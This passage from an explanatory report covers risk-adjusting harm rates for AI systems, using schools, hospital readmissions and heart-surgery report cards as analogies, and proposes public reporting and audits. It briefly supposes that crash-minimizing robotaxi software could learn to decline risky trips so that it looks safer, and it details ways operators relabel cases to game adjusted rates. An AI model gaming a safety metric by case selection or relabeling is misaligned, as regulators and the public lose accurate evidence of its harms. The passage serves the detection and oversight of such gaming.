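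- **Type A:** how much better the child does than at a typical school, for any reason. The reason may be good teaching, able classmates or a prosperous neighborhood.
- **Type B:** how much better the child does than at a school with the same kind of pupils and neighborhood but average teaching and leadership.

Parents choosing a school care about the Type A effect, but officials deciding whether to reward the staff should care about the Type B effect, because the staff did not create the neighborhood. A school in a poor area could have excellent teachers and a large Type B effect, but parents might still reasonably choose a different school.

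Both measures adjust for the child's own background. For a taxi passenger, the equivalent is adjusting for where and when they want to travel. The passenger wants the safest service for that trip, regardless of whether the software, the route or a trained remote operator makes it safe. A regulator testing the software needs to separate its effect from the other two.

The comparison with schools is imperfect because a taxi company, unlike most schools, can move to an easier neighborhood. Choosing where to work is part of how the company operates, so even an official judging it might want to count some conditions that a Type B measure would remove.

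#### Why the narrower effect is harder to estimate

Type B effects are much harder to estimate than Type A effects. Raudenbush and Willms point out that researchers can often measure pupils' backgrounds well but rarely measure the quality of teaching. Researchers instead estimate how much the neighborhood matters, subtract that from the results, and treat what remains as the effect of the school's work. If schools in prosperous areas also have better teachers, this method attributes some of the effect of good teaching to the neighborhood. If the best teachers work in poor areas, it underestimates how much the neighborhood matters. For example, a government agency in Thailand sent newly trained teachers, who tended to be relatively effective, to remote schools with some of the country's most disadvantaged pupils.

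The same error could affect AI harm rates. Suppose that driving downtown doubles any robotaxi's crash rate, but the companies that operate downtown have software that is twice as safe as that of the companies that operate in the suburbs. Both groups could then have 2 crashes per million miles. An analyst who estimated the effect of driving downtown by comparing the two groups would conclude that it has none, and the adjusted crash rates would not show that the downtown companies have safer software.

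Raudenbush and Willms estimate the effect of pupils' earlier test scores by comparing pupils within the same school, so that differences between schools don't distort it. An analyst of robotaxis could likewise estimate the effect of driving downtown by comparing crash rates downtown and elsewhere within each company that operates in both. The analyst could also use human drivers' crash rates, although conditions that are hard for people are not always equally hard for software.

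The distinction doesn't always matter in practice. In data on 5,054 pupils at 20 Scottish secondary schools, Raudenbush and Willms found no statistically significant effect of classmates' earlier reading scores on English exam results. Adjusting for that feature of the schools would therefore have changed little.

### The dispute over adjusting for poverty

American hospitals have argued for years about their patients' poverty, which they do not fully control but can partly overcome. Since October 2012, under CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Medicare (the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people) has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return more often than expected. Poor patients return more often than others. Analysts usually identify them by their enrollment in both Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes.

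The case against adjusting is that it can excuse worse care. The US health department's planning and evaluation office (ASPE) made this case to Congress in *Social Risk Factors and Performance in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2020). It argued that hospitals can prevent some readmissions of poor patients by planning their discharge carefully, arranging follow-up care and referring them to social services. If the formula allows for worse results among poor patients, a hospital has less reason to take these steps, and the gap in results between poor patients and others becomes harder to see.

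The argument for adjusting is that it protects hospitals from blame for poverty itself. Alberti, Teigland and Nerenz (2020), in *To design equitable value-based payment systems, we must adjust for social risk*, reply that a patient's outcome differs from the quality of care, and that the health department did not adequately support its claim about excusing poor care. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* cites an estimate that community factors account for roughly 60% of the variation in hospitals' readmission rates. Penalties also take money from the hospitals that treat the most poor patients and may discourage others from treating them, a risk that ASPE acknowledges.

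There is some evidence for each side. An earlier report, ASPE's *Social Risk Factors and Performance Under Medicare’s Value-Based Purchasing Programs*, found that poor patients were more likely to return than other patients of the same hospital, so the difference can't be entirely due to poor patients using worse hospitals. But it also found that a patient's chance of returning depended on the hospital, which could be due to worse care, a lack of resources or unrecorded differences between patients. Even the gap within hospitals could reflect worse care, because many hospitals might treat poor patients worse in similar ways.

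Congress compromised by requiring Medicare, starting in fiscal year 2019, to compare each hospital with others that have a similar share of poor patients, while keeping total payments the same. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification* examined 3,173 hospitals and found that the new method reduced the number penalized from 2,509 to 2,381. Hospitals with the most poor patients had the largest reduction. Both methods used the same patients and readmissions, so the change came entirely from the choice of comparison group.

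By the 2026 fiscal year, the average penalty was 0.33% for hospitals with the largest share of poor patients and 0.35% for those with the smallest, according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. Comparing hospitals only with similar ones tends to even out the average penalties between groups, so these figures don't show that the groups provide equally good care.

#### How the benchmark can excuse a bad system

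A fault in an AI system can also make it do worse for some people. Suppose an app for detecting skin cancer misses 5% of tumors on light skin and 15% on dark skin because its developer trained it mostly on pictures of light skin. At a clinic where half the tumors are on dark skin, it misses 10% overall. If an analyst adjusts for skin color using the app's own results at other clinics, the clinic's observed-to-expected ratio is 1, which hides the fault. If dermatologists miss 5% of tumors regardless of skin color, using their miss rate as the benchmark gives a ratio of 2.

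Adjusting for a group of users therefore excuses bad performance if the benchmark has the same fault. ASPE's criteria support adjustment when patients' needs cause the difference in outcomes, and weigh against it when provider bias does. The app doesn't qualify for adjustment under these criteria because dermatologists, in this example, find the two groups equally easy to diagnose.

ASPE recommends publishing results separately for poor patients and others, and giving more help to hospitals that treat many poor patients. Jaffery and Gelb Safran, in *Addressing social risk factors in value-based payment*, similarly propose adjusting the payment but not the performance score. This approach is sensible for AI too. A company that serves many people in distress could get more money or staff for that work, while regulators publish how often its chatbot fails those users. The company would have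 less reason to turn them away, and the adjustment would not hide its failures.

### Who should choose the common mix

As systems B and C showed earlier, the choice of a common mix can decide which system comes first. The table compares them on three mixes (C causes 1 harm per million easy uses and 12 per million hard ones):

| Common mix | System B: harms per million | System C: harms per million | Safer system |
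|---|---|---|---|
| 95% easy, 5% hard | 1.8 | 1.6 | **C** |
| 60% easy, 40% hard | 4.1 | 5.4 | **B** |
| 40% easy, 60% hard | 5.4 | 7.6 | **B** |

The makers of B and C could disagree about which mix to use without either making a mathematical error. The maker of C would naturally prefer the first mix and could argue that 95% easy might be the true industry average if most AI companies are still cautious. The maker of B could reply that people do 40% of their work in hard conditions and that AI will eventually have to do the same.

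A company should not choose the mix for a public ranking that includes its own product. Lin and colleagues warn that operators can influence a result by choosing the baseline, and they recommend specifying how analysts will build the comparison before anyone interprets the data. Using the industry's average mix doesn't fully solve this, because every company's adjusted rate changes when the largest company expands into harder work.

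The mix of work people do is a better default for public comparisons because AI companies don't set it and it changes slowly. But it may include uses that nobody should attempt. For example, if a city asks everyone to stay off the roads in a flood, a standard that gives weight to flood driving rewards a skill the city would prefer nobody to use.

Choosing a mix also involves value judgments. *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023) argues that health payers should use risk adjustment to serve social goals, including equity, and not just to predict spending. A transport regulator might similarly give extra weight to late-night trips in poor neighborhoods with few buses, even though they are a small share of driving. Officials can defend this weighting openly, but they should not present the result as a neutral average.

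For public rankings, a regulator or statistical agency should choose the mix of deployment conditions and publish it before seeing the results. A hospital or city buying a system should use the mix it expects to face, even if that reverses the regulator's ranking.

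## How operators can game an adjusted rate, and what they should publish

Fixing the common mix in advance stops operators from choosing one that favors them, but they still decide which uses to accept and how to record them. Either choice can lower an adjusted harm rate without making the system safer. Some of the best evidence on how people respond to published, adjusted rates comes from American heart surgery.

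### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' recorded health. The state had not planned to name surgeons, but the newspaper Newsday sued for their results and printed them a year later, as Zhang (2011) recounts in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons from November 1992.

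Surgeons had good reason to care about these rates. MDedge describes a study of New York's data from 1989 to 2002 that found surgeons with low grades were more likely to retire or stop practicing, although hospitals with good results gained no market share.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using Medicare records of about 970,000 elderly bypass patients and 1.77 million elderly people admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can turn down most bypass patients because the operation is rarely an emergency. But hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so their records show what happened to people who might have needed surgery, whether or not they got it.

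| Change that the researchers attribute to report cards | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending in the year before (a measure of illness) | 4% to 5% lower | 2% to 3% higher |
| Deaths within a year | **1.0 to 1.2 percentage points lower** | **0.45 points higher** |
| Readmissions with heart failure within a year | 0.1 to 0.3 points higher | 0.5 points higher |

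The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to affect decisions. The statistical evidence that deaths rose among heart attack patients is weak, but there is no sign that they fell, as they did among bypass patients. Dranove and colleagues argue that bypass deaths fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people, whereas earlier studies had credited better surgery.

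Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in the hospital the year before. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, which open blocked arteries from the inside. The report cards' effect on readmissions with heart failure was about 2.3 percentage points worse for these sicker patients than for healthier ones, on a base of 9.4%.

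The one benefit the researchers found was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. They still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end too early to show whether surgeons improved later.

### Studies that found less avoidance or better care

*Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality* (Chen and Meinecke, 2012) examines Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when surgeons already had a reason to select patients but patients could not yet see the report cards. The program lowered the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points. Either choosing healthier patients or operating better should have lowered it by more than that, so Chen and Meinecke concluded that surgeons had done neither in the short term.

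The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes* describes two more studies. Chou, Deily and Lu found that after Pennsylvania put its report cards online, deaths after bypass surgery fell by roughly 5% to 10% in areas where hospitals competed, at an extra cost of about $2,000 per case. The patients who had surgery were no healthier than before. Joynt, Jha and colleagues found that heart attack patients had fewer angioplasties in three states that published results than in seven that did not, but heart attack deaths were no higher in the three states. Doctors there may have been turning down patients the procedure would not have helped.

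Dranove and colleagues' method of identifying selection also has a problem. Chen (2009), in *Why Are Health Care Report Cards So Bad (Good)?*, points out that report cards also lead patients to choose different surgeons, which can change the average health of surgical patients even if surgeons refuse nobody. A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate this effect from surgeons turning patients away. This weakens the evidence that surgeons avoided sick patients more than it weakens the finding that sick patients did worse.

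Surveys of surgeons suggest that some avoidance was real. In a 1995 Pennsylvania survey that Chen cites, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York survey in which surgeons considered two patients with the same surgical risk. One needed a bypass, which counted in the published rates, and the other needed an aortic repair, which did not. Two-thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

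New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery also fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to Leivaditis and colleagues. Better care may well explain much of the fall, but we can't tell how much from a rate that covers only people who had the operation. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that reviews find mostly positive effects of public reporting on patients, but that the studies differ widely. Avoidance is therefore a possible result of publishing adjusted rates, and a risk to plan for.

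### Choosing cases that are safer than they look

Adjustment can only use recorded information, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the record contains. Suppose a formula assigns each of 1,000 patients a 4% risk of death, but the surgeon can tell that half have a 2% risk and half a 6% risk. Operating on all 1,000 would lead to 40 deaths, as expected. Operating on only the safer 500 would lead to 10 deaths instead of the expected 20, so the observed-to-expected ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5 with no change in skill.

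Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even without such private knowledge. A weak surgeon is harder to tell from a strong one when both treat easy cases, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, while a few lucky survivals do little to improve one. A poor formula adds another reason. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that if a model underestimates the risk of the sickest patients, doctors who treat them will wrongly appear to underperform.

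An AI operator could have far more private information than a surgeon. Suppose the public data for a robotaxi service put all downtown miles between midnight and 4 a.m. in one stratum, where human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles. The company also has live video from its fleet, records of near misses and the closing times of bars. From these it can tell that human drivers would have 4 crashes per million miles on half of the requested miles and 12 on the other half. If the robotaxis are exactly as safe as human drivers and the company accepts only the safer half, they will have 4 crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 8, and will look 50% safer.

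Nobody at the company needs to intend this, because a program designed to minimize crashes would learn to decline the same trips.

#### Ways to detect selection

Dranove and colleagues detected selection by following everyone who might have needed surgery. The equivalent for robotaxis would be to count crashes on all requested trips, which a taxi company can rarely do.

An auditor could also divide the stratum by the company's own risk predictions. The benchmark for the accepted trips would then be 4 instead of 8, and the false advantage would disappear. The auditor would need predictions recorded before each trip, since a company could otherwise revise them after a crash.

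The simplest check is for the operator to publish how much work it turned away. Chen argues that New York's report cards partly did this by listing the number of operations beside the death rate. A weak surgeon who refused sick patients would have fewer operations, and so could not fully imitate a strong one. In Chen's model, the operation count stops working as a check when referring doctors send the sickest patients to the best surgeon, who then has a reason to refuse some of them. Total volume would be even less useful for AI, because an operator can replace refused work with easy work, so readers need the number of accepted and refused uses in each stratum.

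Readers can use that number to work out how strong selection would have to be to explain a result. In the robotaxi example, the company refused half of the requested miles, so those miles would need to be only three times as risky as the accepted ones to explain the whole advantage. If the company had refused 2% of the miles, those miles would need to be about 51 times as risky, which is much harder to believe.

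#### Choosing what to rate

Whether agencies rate hospitals or individual surgeons may also affect selection. Zhang found no overall change in how New York hospitals assigned risky patients to surgeons. But in Manhattan, where competition was intense, hospitals sent more of their riskiest patients to their best surgeons after the state published hospital rates. This effect weakened after the state published surgeons' rates, perhaps because the best surgeons no longer wanted those patients.

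A chatbot company that sends sensitive conversations to a safer model could face the same conflict. If it published only a rate for each model, the safer model's team would have a reason to resist taking the hardest conversations. If it published a rate for the whole product, the company would benefit from sending those conversations to the safer model.

Agencies can also leave the most dangerous cases out of the main rate. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less likely to avoid high-risk patients after some places stopped counting deaths from heart attacks with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. AI regulators could report conversations with people in immediate danger separately. But operators could then hide failures by wrongly classifying them in the excluded category. Operators should therefore still publish the number of cases and harms in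 that category.

### Changing the labels

Operators can also lower an adjusted rate by changing how they record the same work. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) found a large distortion of this kind in six Dutch hospitals. The hospitals' expected deaths included a predicted risk for every admission, even though a patient can die only once. Against a norm of 100, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 127 for patients admitted once in five years and 35 for those admitted more than 20 times.

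At the hospital with the best overall ratio, 65, 9.1% of admissions came from patients admitted more than 20 times, compared with 1.6% at the hospital with the worst ratio, 114. The researchers found a bias, not deliberate manipulation, and the care may also have differed. But a hospital could lower its ratio by splitting one course of treatment into several short stays. The researchers also cite an English study in which hospitals differed in how they recorded patients' other illnesses and classified admissions as emergencies, which affected the number of deaths expected at each hospital.

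The invented system A from earlier sections shows how little relabeling an operator would need to game the adjusted rate. The middle column below uses the correct labels. In the next column, the operator labels 1 million easy uses as hard. In the last column, it labels the uses correctly but records 5 of the 10 harms in hard conditions as having happened in easy ones.

| | Correct labels | 1 million easy uses labeled hard | 5 hard harms labeled easy |
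|---|---|---|---|
| Easy conditions | 18 harms in 9 million uses | 16 harms in 8 million uses | 23 harms in 9 million uses |
| Hard conditions | 10 harms in 1 million uses | 12 harms in 2 million uses | 5 harms in 1 million uses |
| Crude rate per million | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.58 | **0.50** | 0.58 |
| Directly standardized rate per million | 5.2 | **3.6** | **3.5** |

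Either kind of relabeling makes A look safer than B, whose directly standardized rate is 4.1. The relabeling in the last column changes only five labels among 10 million uses. It doesn't change the observed-to-expected ratio, which doesn't use the stratum of each harm.

An AI operator could do this in many ways. A robotaxi company could classify more streets as complex, and a medical company could record more of its patients' other illnesses. A chatbot company could make its distress detector more sensitive, which would add calm people to the high-risk group. It could also start a new conversation whenever a user paused for 10 minutes, which would add conversations to the denominator but no people. These cases are hypothetical, and an operator could have innocent reasons for some of the changes. For example, a more sensitive detector might catch people the old one missed.

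The best protection against gaming is to use labels the operator doesn't control, such as the hour from a clock or the road class from a government map. Where the operator must assign a label itself, it should do so before the use begins and keep the original label. If it changes a definition, it should publish the rates under both the old and new definitions for at least one period, so readers can see how much of the change in the rate comes from the new definition.

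### A minimum public report

The closest thing to a common standard for driverless cars is the *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). RAVE stands for "Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation." Researchers from universities, insurers, Waymo, Cruise and other organizations wrote the checklist to help people conduct and judge studies of crash rates. It has 15 recommendations, divided into smaller items. Researchers should follow a "required" item if it applies and the data allow it, while "recommended" items are optional.

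The table lists the items in a proposed minimum report for operators of any AI system. For each item, it gives the distortion the item would expose and the nearest item on the checklist.

| What to publish | Distortion it exposes | RAVE checklist |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a harmful event, including the rule for harms after a handover | A low rate that comes from a narrow definition | Addressing differences in reporting is required |
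| Harms and exposure in each stratum | An easy deployment mix, dilution by harmless uses, and relabeling | A statistical summary of both groups is recommended |
| Eligibility rules and the date of each change | An apparent improvement that comes from stricter screening | Locations are required and other driving conditions recommended, with no specific item on rule changes |
| Refused and handed-over uses in each stratum | Selection on private information, and harms that move to someone else's record | No item |
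| The source of the benchmark and the conditions it covers | A comparison with people doing harder work | Naming data sources is required, but addressing differences in exposure is only recommended |
| Crude and adjusted rates | A result that depends on the choice of adjustment | Testing how methods affect the result is recommended |
| 95% intervals | Good luck that looks like safety | Accounting for major sources of uncertainty is required |
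| Conditions with little or no data | Claims that go beyond the system's record | Discussing the limits of the study is required |

For the hypothetical robotaxi service, one line of this report might read, "Downtown, midnight to 4 a.m., 2 million miles requested, 1 million accepted, 4 crashes, 8 expected." A reader could see that the company had turned down half of the requested miles. If the line left out the miles requested, it would look like good evidence of safe driving.

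The checklist gives too little weight to differences in exposure by making that item optional. Adjusting for roads cut Autopilot's apparent advantage from 43% to 10%, so the adjustment can decide a study's result. The item may be optional because researchers often lack data on when and where people drive, but the definition of "required" already allows for missing data.

It is easier to understand why the checklist has no item on refused uses. It is meant for researchers, who usually can't see the requests a company declined, and it focuses on driverless cars. An operator doesn't have that excuse, because its own software decides which requests to decline.

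The checklist requires more than the minimum report in some ways. It requires a description of the method detailed enough for someone else to repeat the analysis. It also requires researchers to make reasonable choices that lean toward understating the safety of automation when the right choice is unclear. That rule is sensible for comparing AI with people, but it doesn't help much for comparing two AI operators, since an assumption that makes one look less safe makes the other look safer by comparison.

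The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. If one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000, both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash. But the first fleet has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, and the second has 50% fewer.

### What the law requires

Existing rules mostly require reports of incidents, not the information needed to adjust a harm rate. The US crash-reporting order, for example, leaves out mileage. Lin and colleagues note that California has now adopted safety reporting for automated vehicles that covers more than its disengagement reports did. Makers of medical devices, including some AI software, must report deaths and serious injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration, which warns that these reports alone cannot show how often harm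 occurs.

The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems in use and report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act doesn't require them to publish exposure by stratum or an adjusted harm rate.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorized self-driving vehicles perform and to publish a report every year. That annual report could become a good place to publish adjusted rates. The TRL report *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* proposes dividing the data by the conditions known to affect risk, and suggests that different uses of automated vehicles may need different safety targets. It also warns that early fleets will drive too few miles for a direct comparison with conventional vehicles.

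### Secrecy, privacy and independent audit

Companies may object that publishing exposure by stratum reveals where their customers are. Waymo already publishes its mileage for small map cells while competing for riders, so at least one large operator can do this. A company with a stronger case for secrecy could publish its figures a few months late, or give the detailed version only to a regulator.

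Some eligibility rules are riskier to reveal than others. If a chatbot company published the exact phrases that send a conversation to a safer model, users could avoid those phrases. The company could instead publish the general rule, the date of each change and the share of conversations affected, and show the exact phrases to an auditor.

Small strata pose a greater privacy risk. Combining them protects the people they describe, but an operator that chooses which strata to combine can hide a bad result by merging it with a good one, so a regulator should set the rule beforehand. Operators can also exploit minimum sizes for reporting. New York named only surgeons with at least 200 bypass operations in three years, which protected surgeons from being judged on very few cases. Under a similar rule, an AI company could split a risky service into products too small to be reported separately,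 so each product's harms should still count in the company's total.

Publishing more tables doesn't prove that the numbers are true. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator has the best data but also an interest in the result. They recommend outside audits, controlled access to data and independent replication where possible, without excluding the operator from the work.

An auditor of harm rates would need to do at least four things:

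- Check every recorded harm against the original log, because a few changed labels can transform an adjusted rate.
- Relabel a random sample of ordinary uses without knowing how they ended.
- Compare the operator's own risk predictions for accepted and refused uses in the same stratum.
- Search for harms that the operator didn't record, for example in complaints, insurance claims or hospital records.

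The sample of ordinary uses can be small. If half of system A's "hard" uses were really easy ones, checking 10 of them at random would miss the problem only about once in 1,000 audits. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, an auditor would need to check about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Unrecorded harms are much harder to find, because there is no list of them to sample from.

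Audits also depend on records that operators must decide to keep before launch. Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Records of refused requests are especially easy to lose, because an operator has little commercial reason to store details of a ride or conversation that never took place. A regulator that wants to check for selection should therefore require those records as a condition of the operator's first permit.
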